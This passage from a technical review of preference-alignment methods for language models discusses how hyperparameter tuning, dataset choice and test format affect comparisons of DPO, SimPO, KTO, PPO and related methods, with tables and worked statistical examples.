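| SimPO | Pairwise | Ratio* | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
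| ORPO | Pairwise | Odds | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Ratio | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | Ratio | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Ratio | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Odds | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

*SimPO has no reference policy. Gorbatovski and colleagues treat it as a ratio to a uniform one.

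On summaries, seven of the eight methods score within 2.4 points of each other, probably because the task is too easy to separate them. The 3B chat models are also close together, but their scores are much lower. Among the 8B chat models, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one on both tests, and the two groups' averages on AlpacaEval 2 differ by 5.1 points. The same split appears with Mistral 7B and in the 8B models' MT-Bench scores, which came from a different judge, Kimi K2.5. In maths, the two groups overlap at 7B and separate at 14B, by about 1.5 points on average.

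To test whether a chance grouping of methods could produce such a split, we can compare it with all 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four. At 8B, the pairwise–pointwise division gave the largest difference of any division on every chat test, for a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest possible with 70 divisions. At 3B, it gave the largest difference on two of the four measures and no difference on MT-Bench.

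The type of score mattered much less. ORPO uses odds and the other pairwise methods don't, yet they all performed similarly. ORPO's top score at 8B slightly overstates its performance. Averaged over each method's three best settings, ORPO's score falls to 25.7%, the lowest of the pairwise methods but still well above the best pointwise method at 22.8%.

The most direct evidence comes from a side experiment that kept the score fixed and changed only how the loss used it. Gorbatovski and colleagues took two further types of score from other papers and made a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each. In maths at 14B, the pairwise version scored 31.6% against 29.2% with the score from AlphaPO, and 28.4% against 27.5% with one from f-DPO. However, the pairwise f-DPO loss did worse than all four pointwise methods in the table, and 4.4 points worse than ordinary DPO, so a bad type of score can matter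 a great deal. The study therefore supports only the narrower claim that choosing between log-ratios and log-odds makes little difference.

Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation for why pairwise losses do better is that pointwise losses also train the model on something irrelevant to the ranking. If the preferred answer has a score of 3 and the rejected one 2, with β at 1, the pairwise loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31, while ASFT's pointwise loss is −log σ(3) − log σ(−2), or 2.18. Subtracting 2.5 from both scores gives 0.5 and −0.5. This leaves the ranking, the gap and the pairwise loss unchanged, but lowers the pointwise loss to 0.95. The pointwise loss therefore trains the model to shift all the scores on a prompt together, and a model of limited size may use capacity on such shifts that it could have used on difficult pairs.

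They tested the idea with tiny neural networks on artificial data. When some prompts had higher scores for all their answers, pairwise losses ranked answers better at a medium network size, but not clearly at the smallest size, where the ranges overlapped, or at larger sizes. Without that bias, all the losses did equally well. This fits the main results, where the gap appeared at 8B and not on the easiest or hardest tasks. However, the explanation came after the results, and "intermediate difficulty" has no independent measure here, so the theory can't yet be used to predict which new set-ups will show the gap.

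The SFT stage could also change how the methods rank. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the 8B chat experiment with different amounts of SFT data. With 10% of UltraChat, about 21,000 conversations, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. With only 3%, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, although it came last of the eight methods with the full dataset. A paper that used a weak SFT checkpoint could therefore rank some methods in the opposite order from a paper that used a stronger one.

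The eight methods do not include KTO, PPO or GRPO. The results don't show whether KTO behaves like the pointwise group, even though it learns from single answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues say that their conclusions may not hold for online training, where the model's own answers keep changing the data.

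## Tuning every method with equal effort

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods share a base model, a dataset and a codebase. Each method has hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose before training, such as β and the learning rate (the size of each update to the model). *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common practice in which researchers search over many settings for the new method, keep the best, and compare it with a baseline at one fixed default. The new method can then score higher even if the two are equally good.

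### How tuning can create a winner

The best recent demonstration comes from outside alignment. LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a model by training small matrices added to it, and many papers claim to improve on it. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared it with nine of its successors and searched over the learning rate for every one. The best results then came within 1–2% of each other. Here are plain LoRA and one successor, PiSSA, on maths problems with the small model Gemma-3-1B (accuracy in per cent, average of three runs):

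| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 15.7 | 19.5 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5 | **20.7** |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | **20.5** | 19.1 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8 | 15.5 |

PiSSA and LoRA perform equally well at their best settings. But a paper that used only the first learning rate for both methods would report a clear win for PiSSA, and one that used only the last would report a clear win for LoRA. Lee and colleagues checked 64 earlier LoRA papers and found that 46 used a single fixed learning rate.

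So giving both methods identical settings can favour one of them. For example, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with a new variant, HyPO, using the learning rate and β from Zephyr's DPO recipe for both, and calls this a fair one-to-one comparison. If anything, those settings should favour DPO. The comparison is a fair test of what the new loss does at those settings, but it doesn't show which method is better once both are tuned.

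Tuning the baseline sometimes shrinks a method's advantage without eliminating it. Papers had claimed that new optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into updates, train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made it up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for models with 1.2B parameters the speedup was about 1.1 times.

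### How much the settings matter for DPO

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how the settings of a single alignment method, DPO, affect its results. They took five sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, put each through the same kind of SFT stage, and then trained them with DPO on about 259,000 pairs from the Dolci-Instruct dataset. At each size they tried 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and β, nine of which were common to all sizes. They scored the models on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat tests with an LLM judge (AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating). The other seven were "static" tests that need no judge, among them GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

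At 4B, the best and worst DPO settings were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is a rating system from chess in which a lead of d points implies a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the best setting should beat the worst 84.5% of the time. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, a win rate of 73.3%. The worst settings scored below the SFT model, so a reader who saw only those runs would conclude that DPO does harm. The grid varied the learning rate and β by only a factor of eight each.

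The 295-point gap looks large partly because it compares the best and worst settings, and a wider grid would have made it larger. Mahadik and colleagues also trained each setting with only one seed, so some of the gap may be chance. But if poor settings lower a baseline's score by even a fraction of that gap, an equally good method will look clearly better.

Copying good settings from elsewhere does not solve this. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback and measured what they call regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. The table is based on the average of all eleven benchmark scores, which were first put on a common scale.

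| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci (learning rate, β) | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci's best used on UltraFeedback | Regret, the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

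At 8B and 14B, the best of the nine settings for UltraFeedback was the worst for Dolci, and vice versa. This may be partly due to the datasets' size rather than their content. One pass over UltraFeedback takes about 469 updates, against 2,031 for Dolci, and a higher learning rate could make up for the shorter training. Each method needs to be tuned separately on each training dataset, because a study that tunes on one and reuses the settings on the rest can mistake bad settings for a method that generalises badly.

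Tuning on a small model to save money is also risky, even when that model is close in size to the larger one. The best of the nine settings for the 1.7B model had a regret of 0.997 at 4B, while the best for the 0.6B model did tolerably at 8B, with a regret of 0.29.

### Running an equal search

The simplest rule is to give every method the same number of training runs, including failed ones. Grid search makes this difficult because methods have different numbers of settings. With three values for each setting, DPO needs nine runs to cover learning rate and β, while SimPO needs 27 because it also has the margin γ. Drawing settings at random from each method's ranges lets both methods have the same number of runs, such as 20.

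Giving each method the same number of tuning runs doesn't give each the same amount of compute. At the speeds Ivison and colleagues reported, DPO could complete about eight runs in the time PPO takes to complete one. Matching either the number of runs or the compute time is defensible if the paper states which it matched.

Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) argue in *Show Your Work* that when tuning budgets differ, a method that wins with the smaller budget would still win with a larger one, but a win with the larger budget may be due to the extra tuning. *ξ-DPO* (2026) lists three values of β for DPO, twelve combinations for a rival called R-DPO, and only two values for its own new method's setting. This appears to favour the rivals, but a short list can also result from earlier experiments that nobody counted. Dodge and colleagues concede that there is often no way to measure how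 much past experience went into narrowing a range. *ξ-DPO* says that a calculation before training can supply the value, which would be a real advantage.

If the best hyperparameter value is the highest or lowest one tried, a better one may lie outside the range. The remedy is to extend the range and run again, for the baseline as well as the new method. In Mahadik and colleagues' table, every winner on UltraFeedback used the highest learning rate in the grid, and every winner on Dolci used the lowest β. They rightly describe these as preferences within the grid, not as optimal values.

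The prompts used to choose a method's settings should not be used for its final score. Suppose all of a method's settings are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of five settings will score about 1.2 points above the true average, and the best of 24 about 1.9 points above. Trying more settings therefore gives a method a larger unearned advantage, which disappears only when the chosen setting is scored on new prompts. Ahrabian and colleagues chose their SFT checkpoint by its score on the test set. Mahadik and colleagues chose and scored settings on the same benchmarks, which matters less because they were studying the settings, not ranking methods.

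Selecting settings by validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out preference pairs, takes little compute but worked badly. The settings with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.50 on the static ones, and at 0.6B the selected setting was the worst in the grid for chat. One difficulty is that the loss includes β, so losses at different values of β are not on the same scale. But when Mahadik and colleagues compared learning rates at a fixed β, the rank correlation between validation loss and overall benchmark performance still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size. Preference accuracy on the training pairs was an excellent guide at the two smallest sizes and close to useless at the other three.

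Selecting by validation loss worked better in an earlier set of their runs, which used a different SFT stage and wider ranges. Average regret was 0.16 on static tests, though still 0.39 on chat. It seems safest to select with the same kind of score the final test uses, such as a win rate on a separate set of prompts.

The best settings can depend on which score is used to choose them. At 4B, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the chat tests and 2 × 10⁻⁶ on the static tests, five times as high. At 8B and 14B the difference was tenfold. The same settings mostly did well across the chat tests, but the settings that did well often differed between static tests, as one would expect from tests of such different abilities. Consistent results across the chat tests don't prove that those tests are right, because LLM judges can share a bias. In a study of both preference and factual accuracy, a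 model tuned for win rate may not show the method's best factual accuracy. Researchers should decide before training which score they will use to choose the settings, or choose settings separately for each score and report both scores for both models.

When tuning a single method, stopping the worst settings early saves compute. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. Training nine settings for 30% of the way and finishing only the best three would take as much compute as 4.8 full runs instead of 9. Partial runs should not be used to compare methods, however, because Wen and colleagues found that the order of two optimizers can flip late in training, as the learning rate falls.

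### Seventeen algorithms with the same grid

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tuned each of 17 algorithms by trying three values for each of three hyperparameters, or 27 combinations. They tuned the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty for every algorithm, along with a third hyperparameter specific to that algorithm. They used two datasets, Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF, and trained on the summaries twice, once with a reward model and once with a rule. This took more than 3,500 training runs. The table shows the win rates (%) of some of the tuned models over the SFT model, according to a 7B judge.

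| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

REINFORCE is an older, simpler method related to PPO, and best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several answers it has generated. IPO ties for second place on one dataset but barely beats the SFT model on the other, a difference that a study of only one dataset would have missed.

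PPO's poor result is harder to interpret. It trails DPO by about 10 points, whereas Ivison and colleagues found it slightly ahead. But Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, so DPO, like PPO, learned from newly generated answers. The grid also used sampling temperature as PPO's third hyperparameter and left out the clipping range ε and all value-model settings, so PPO may have been tuned less effectively than the other methods despite getting the same number of runs.

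The ranges were probably too narrow as well. The lowest learning rate in the grid, 10⁻⁷, performed best in at least 33 of roughly 50 combinations of algorithm and task, including every combination with DPO or GRPO. Some of the listed best settings used 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is not in the stated grid.

Spangher and colleagues first filtered the runs by reward and by word overlap with reference summaries, then had the judge compare the remaining runs with the SFT model. Reward alone was not enough because some runs had scored highly by collapsing into the same repeated output. The judge was right only about 70% of the time, and each comparison used 200 prompts, so gaps of a few points in the table mean little. The policy was a 2B Gemma model, and the ranking may not hold for larger models. The study is most useful as a list of methods worth including in a comparison, with DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE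 near the top.

### Peak performance and expected performance

Even after a fair search, researchers have to choose which results to report. The best result shows what a method can do for someone who can run the whole search, but a reader who can only do three runs needs to know what those three will probably achieve.

With this second reader in mind, Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one safety dataset, tested it on prompts from another, and scored the answers with a reward model. The three methods performed similarly at their best settings. DPO's answers beat the SFT model's on 60.7% of prompts, LN-DPO's on about 62% and SimPO's on about 64%. DPO got worse faster than the others when the settings were not the best ones. Its win rate against SimPO was 47.5%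 when both used their best settings and 44.3% when both used settings at the 75th percentile of their own runs. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend SimPO as a starting point, mainly for its robustness.

However, a percentile depends on the range of settings searched. DPO's β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ranged from 1 to 2.5. A wider search will usually include more bad runs. SimPO also had 24 combinations of its own settings, compared with five for DPO and six for LN-DPO, so it had more chances to reach a high peak. The evidence for similar peaks is therefore stronger than the evidence for a difference in robustness.

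Dodge and colleagues offer a way to report both kinds of performance at once. Train N models at randomly drawn settings and sort their validation scores from lowest, v₍₁₎, to highest, v₍N₎. The expected best score from k random tries is then approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{k}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{k}\right].$$

The bracket is the chance that the i-th lowest score is the best of k draws. Take two invented methods with nine runs each:

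- A: 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52, 54, 60
- B: 52, 53, 54, 55, 55, 56, 56, 57, 57

With three tries, the chance of finding A's score of 60 is 1 − (8/9)³, or about 30%. Repeating this calculation for every score gives an expected best score of 53.6 for A and 56.3 for B.

The formula lets the same run come up twice, as if each draw went back into the hat. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average whenever k is more than 1 and the scores vary. Their unbiased version draws without replacement:

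$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} v_{(i)}\,\binom{i-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

| Tries (k) | A, Dodge | B, Dodge | A, Tang | B, Tang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 55.0 | 48.4 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 53.6 | 56.3 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| 5 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| 7 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 58.6 | 57.0 |
| 9 | 57.6 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 57.0 |

With one random try, B is expected to score 6.6 points higher than A. With the full search, A scores 3 points higher by Tang and colleagues' formula. A paper that reported only the best scores would therefore favor A for all readers, including those who can do only two runs. A overtakes B at five tries under one formula and at seven under the other, and the unbiased formula is the better default.

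A's advantage also rests on a single run. If the same setting scored 56 with a new seed, A would lose at every budget, so it is worth retraining each method's best setting with several seeds before declaring a winner. Resampling the nine scores to get a confidence interval can't replace these extra runs. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with 50 runs, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at k = 20.

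Readers can draw these curves only if the researchers publish every run. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Practice has improved in places. Wen and colleagues released the logs of their runs, and Mahadik and colleagues released the scores and training costs of their checkpoints. A useful report on a comparison of alignment methods includes at least the range for each setting, how the settings were drawn, the rule for choosing the winner, and the score of every run, including those that diverged.

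## Choosing datasets, and what goes wrong with only one

If a study uses only one training dataset, a method may win because it happens to suit those preference pairs. If it uses only one test dataset, a method may win because the test resembles the training data, or because the researchers made so many choices with that test in mind that the winner fits it by luck. Adding tests doesn't fix a narrow choice of training data. Papers often report a dozen benchmarks for models that were all trained on UltraFeedback, because running another benchmark takes little work, while adding a training dataset means tuning and training every method again.

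### How one training dataset misleads

The lengths of answers in a dataset can favour one loss over another. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A preferred answer of 400 tokens then has a log-ratio of 4, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of 1. The gap of 3 lowers the DPO loss even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. SimPO averages over tokens, so its gap stays the same. DPO can therefore reduce its loss in a way SimPO can't if the preferred answers in the training data are usually longer, but the same change raises DPO's loss if they are usually shorter.

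The share of wrong labels in a dataset can also decide which method wins. Wrong labels should harm KTO less than DPO, because KTO largely ignores examples that the model finds very hard. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) checked the labels of five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the preferred answer got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. This suggests that wrong labels are common, though the share may not be 20–30%, because reward models make mistakes and the two answers in some pairs are nearly identical.

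The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, has clearer labels, but in some pairs the two programs do the same thing and the preferred one only has extra commentary. A method that learns quickly from such pairs may be learning to add comments.

Djuhera and colleagues also measured how much the data matter when the method stays the same. They trained the same models on each dataset with DPO, with identical settings, and ran 14 benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. "ORPO" here is a dataset, not the method, and TuluDPO is the preference data from the open Tülu 3 project.

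| Training data | Average of 14 | Following instructions (IFEval) | School maths (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Science questions (ARC-C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.1 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 57.9 | 55.0 |
| TuluDPO | **54.0** | **80.4** | 79.5 | 67.2 | **57.9** |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 71.7 | **82.0** | 64.6 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 71.6 | 78.5 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
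| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 69.9 | 76.4 | **70.7** | 45.1 |

Someone who tested DPO only with the code pairs would conclude that it improves programming and damages general knowledge. The same pairs did not damage general knowledge in Qwen 2.5 7B. They raised its HumanEval score from 72.7 to 84.5 and left its ARC-C score almost unchanged, at 59.6 compared with 59.2.

Of the five datasets, TuluDPO gave the best average on all eight models the team trained. ORPO came second on three models and UltraFeedback on the other five. TuluDPO's lead may be partly due to its size, since it has about 270,000 pairs and UltraFeedback has only about 60,000. The identical settings are also a weakness, because Mahadik and colleagues found that the best DPO settings for one dataset can be the worst for another.

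This study compares datasets under only one method, so it can't show whether the datasets would rank in the same order under KTO or SimPO. A study that compares methods on only one dataset can't show whether its ranking would hold on other data. The ranking of methods can change with the dataset. In Spangher and colleagues' results, IPO beat KTO on Reddit summaries but lost to it on HH-RLHF.

### How one test misleads

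The best-known risk with a single dataset is that the test data resembles the training data. If a method is trained on Reddit posts and does well on held-out Reddit posts, it may have learned to summarise, or it may have learned only what Reddit summaries look like. Researchers call this an in-distribution test, and a test on clearly different prompts an out-of-distribution test. They need the second to tell whether the method works beyond its training data, and the first to check that it learned from that data at all.

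The test's format can also decide which model ranks higher. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compared two prompts on the same questions from DeepMind Mathematics. One showed worked examples in a style designed for base models, and the other told the model to reason and specified how to write its final answer. With the worked examples, an older Tülu 2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.7 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.2. With the instructions, the Tülu model scored 13.6 and Qwen scored 54.7.

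Repeated selection is harder to spot, because much of it happens outside any formal search. Djuhera and colleagues built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the best pairs in the other five. Their first version had 170,000 pairs and beat TuluDPO's average by 0.2 points on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen. It was weak on code and instruction following, and on competition maths for Llama, so they added 17,000 maths and code pairs, rechecked the scores, and added 3,000 pairs for instruction following. The final version leads by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. The added data may well have helped, but the final scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose that data in response to the same 14 benchmarks on which they report the lead.

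In tests on six more models, UltraMix beat TuluDPO on every one, by 1.1 to 1.9 points. This is good evidence that the mixture isn't fitted to two particular models, but weaker evidence that it would do well on new tasks, because the benchmarks were the same.

### Li's comparison on school maths

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares alignment methods across model sizes, using about 240 training runs in a single codebase. Li trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5B to 7B parameters. All the training data came from the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. SFT used the dataset's solutions, and the preference methods used pairs Li made from the model's own answers. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, generated new answers during training.

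The main test used GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, which are very similar to the training data. Li also tested the 1.5B models on 5,000 competition problems from MATH and on three general tests of science and common sense. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Strict" scoring accepts only answers in the expected format, while "flexible" scoring uses looser rules to find the number.

| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B | General, 1.5B | GSM8K, 3B, strict | GSM8K, 7B, strict | GSM8K, 7B, flexible |
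|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | – | 59.3 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 27.0 | 59.1 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 26.5 | 59.2 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 59.3 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 26.6 | 59.4 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 26.7 | 59.0 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | 26.6 | 59.5 | – | – | – |

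Li draws three main conclusions. First, the choice of method matters on the task the models were trained on and hardly anywhere else. At 1.5B, scores spread across methods by 19.3 points on GSM8K, 0.54 on MATH and 0.47 on the general tests. Second, the ranking depends on model size. SimPO is last at 1.5B and first at 7B. Third, changing DPO's loss function is a waste of effort, since none of 20 variants significantly beat DPO.

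The small spreads are real, but they have a simpler explanation than Li's. Training on school maths barely changed the model's general abilities, whichever method was used. The untrained 1.5B model scored 59.3 on the general tests, and every trained version scored within 0.3 points of that. The choice of method could still affect general abilities after training on general data. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained 8B models on UltraFeedback, models trained with pairwise and pointwise losses differed by about five points on AlpacaEval 2.

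Li also says that the rankings invert on MATH, where SimPO rises from last to second and SGRPO falls from first to fourth. With 5,000 problems and 27% accuracy, the standard error of each score is √(0.27 × 0.73 / 5,000), or about 0.6 points. The gap between the best and worst of the five methods is smaller than that, so their order on MATH is not meaningful.

SimPO's change of rank is more interesting, but several details weaken it. At 3B, the scores mostly reflect answer format. The untrained model got 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring. In Li's original runs at this size, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but cut the flexible one to 44.3%, so whether SFT seems to have taught the model some maths or seriously harmed it depends on the scoring rule.

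Format also matters at 7B. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points with strict scoring, but with flexible scoring DPO is first and SimPO is fourth of five, 4.0 points behind. Li recognises that format drives much of the reversal and suggests that SimPO is better at learning it. That skill would be useful if a program had to read the answers, but it is different from being better at maths.

Even the strict lead is uncertain. On 1,319 problems, a difference of 2.0 points is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. That estimate leaves out variation between training runs. Li found that supposedly separate runs were usually identical, because the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data used its default seed of 0 whatever seed the researcher set. After Li fixed this and repeated the 1.5B runs, SimPO's score fell from 43.4 to 38.7. At 3B, two corrected runs of DPO scored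 16.5 and 12.4. The 7B results still show no variation between seeds, so each one amounts to a single run.

Li also trained the 7B models differently, using LoRA for them but training all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison. To test whether this explains the reversal, Li used LoRA at 3B and found that it made little difference at that size. But this test used the strict 3B scores, which mostly measure format, and Li did no 7B runs without LoRA. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ throughout. In the LoRA comparison by Lee and colleagues, plain LoRA did best on maths at a rate about 600 times as high, so SFT may have gained only 0.6 points at 7B because the model was trained too little.

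Li's SimPO settings are also a problem. Li lists a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5. The bracketed term in SimPO's loss reaches zero when the gap in average log-probability per token between the preferred and rejected answers equals γ/β. At Li's settings that gap is 5, which would make the typical token of the preferred answer about 150 times as probable as that of the rejected one. With a β of 2 and the same γ, the gap is 0.25, or about 1.3 times as probable. SimPO's poor results on small models may be due more to Li's large target gap than to the method.

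Li trained each of the 20 variants on the 1.5B model with five seeds and no tuning. DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, but its difference from DPO was not significant, because the p-value was 0.013 and the threshold, corrected for the number of comparisons, was 0.0026. SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, and it scored 11.5 points lower.

Li states that this design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. That can't be right, because DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, so the standard error of a difference between two five-run averages is about 1 point or more. Even ORPO's 4.1-point lead wasn't large enough to be detected. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 variants reached identical final losses on all five seeds, which seems inconsistent with a results table in which every variant's accuracy varies.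 The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that no untuned variant beat DPO by a large and reliable margin on this dataset. This agrees with what Gorbatovski and colleagues found after tuning and is a reasonable argument for starting with DPO, but it doesn't establish that the variants are equally good.

### Code, where the model and starting point also matter

Sivapiran and Uddin compared DPO with BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers and adds an IPO-style loss to separate the best from the worst. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of five open models with 1.3B to 8B parameters. Each preference pair for correctness contained two programs that the models had written themselves, one that passed its tests and one that failed.

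The starting model made a large difference to DPO's effect. On HumanEval, DPO raised the base Llama 3 8B from 37.2% to 53.0% but lowered the instruction-tuned version from 61.0% to 56.1%. A paper that tested only one of these models could report that DPO improves programming or that it harms it, depending on the model. Even after DPO, the base model scored lower than the instruction-tuned model had before it.

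Sivapiran and Uddin also conclude that the best method depends on the model family, with Llama doing better with DPO and DeepSeek with BoNBoN, but the evidence for this is weaker. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, base Llama scored 53.0% with DPO and 51.8% with BoNBoN, a difference of two problems. On MBPP+, a related test of basic Python, BoNBoN was ahead by about 11 problems out of 378. The small DeepSeek model solved four more HumanEval problems with BoNBoN than with DPO, but the order reversed when training started from the instruction-tuned version.

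Part of the study used GPT-3.5 to score code quality, such as readability and style, from 0 to 10. BoNBoN won about 77% of these comparisons on base models. One of its largest improvements there was 75% for CodeLlama, from 0.48 to 0.84. Both scores are near the bottom of the scale, so the percentage exaggerates the gain for a model that was still very poor. On instruction-tuned Llama, where the scores were high enough to be useful, DPO raised the average from 5.42 to 6.53 and BoNBoN to 6.46.

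Each model trained on its own programs, so any difference between the DeepSeek and Llama results could come from the models or from their pairs. A cleaner design would also train every model on one shared set of pairs.

### Two earlier studies

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of a study with many benchmarks but one training dataset. It compares DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO by training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and running 13 benchmarks. CPO uses no reference policy and adds an SFT term. All four methods used the same learning rate and a β of 0.1. The paper concludes that KTO consistently does best.

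Its own tables are less clear. KTO did lead on GSM8K after the usual SFT stage, with 34.7% against 30.6% for DPO. On seven reasoning tests, the paper gives average scores of 68.8 for KTO and 65.6 for DPO, but DPO's seven scores average 68.3, so KTO's lead is 0.5 points, not 3.2. When training started from an instruction-tuned model, IPO had the best MT-Bench score, CPO the best GSM8K score and DPO the best TruthfulQA score. All four methods did best on MT-Bench with 1,000 to 10,000 of the roughly 63,000 pairs. With one dataset and no tuning, the results don't show whether a method is good or just suits UltraFeedback at those settings.

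Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, paid much more attention to how far the test data differed from the training data. They compared SFT, PPO and best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. Best-of-N uses the reward model without PPO's training, so including it helps show whether the reward model or the training is responsible for a result.

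For summaries, Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on Reddit posts and tested it on other Reddit posts and on news articles. For instructions, they took existing models and generated a fresh test set by the same process as the training data, so that nobody had used it for training or selection. They also tested on two sets that were less similar to the training data, one of which asked for several steps in a single instruction. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer. PPO beat SFT on both the similar and the less similar tests, and its advantage grew as the test data became less like the training data. However, PPO's answers to the same prompt were much less varied than SFT's.

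They also reported the generalisation gap, which is the score on the near test minus the score on the far one. The gap is easy to misread because a worse method can have a smaller one. For example, a method that scores 60% near and 58% far has a smaller gap than one that scores 80% and 65% (2 points against 15), but it is worse on both tests. The gap can also change because one test set has better reference answers than the other. It is best to report both scores and use the gap only to help explain them.

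### A procedure

A comparison should start with at least two training datasets that differ in kind. *DCRM* (2025) distinguishes datasets by where the answers come from and how the preferences were assigned. In some datasets the two answers come from different models, while in others they come from the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred answers is the main influence on DPO's results and that the quality of the rejected answers matters less. Datasets with different names can also overlap. TuluDPO contains a substantial part of UltraFeedback, so a method's wins on both are not independent.

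Then choose tests near to and far from each training set. It saves work if the near test for one dataset is a far test for the other:

| Training data | Near test | Far tests |
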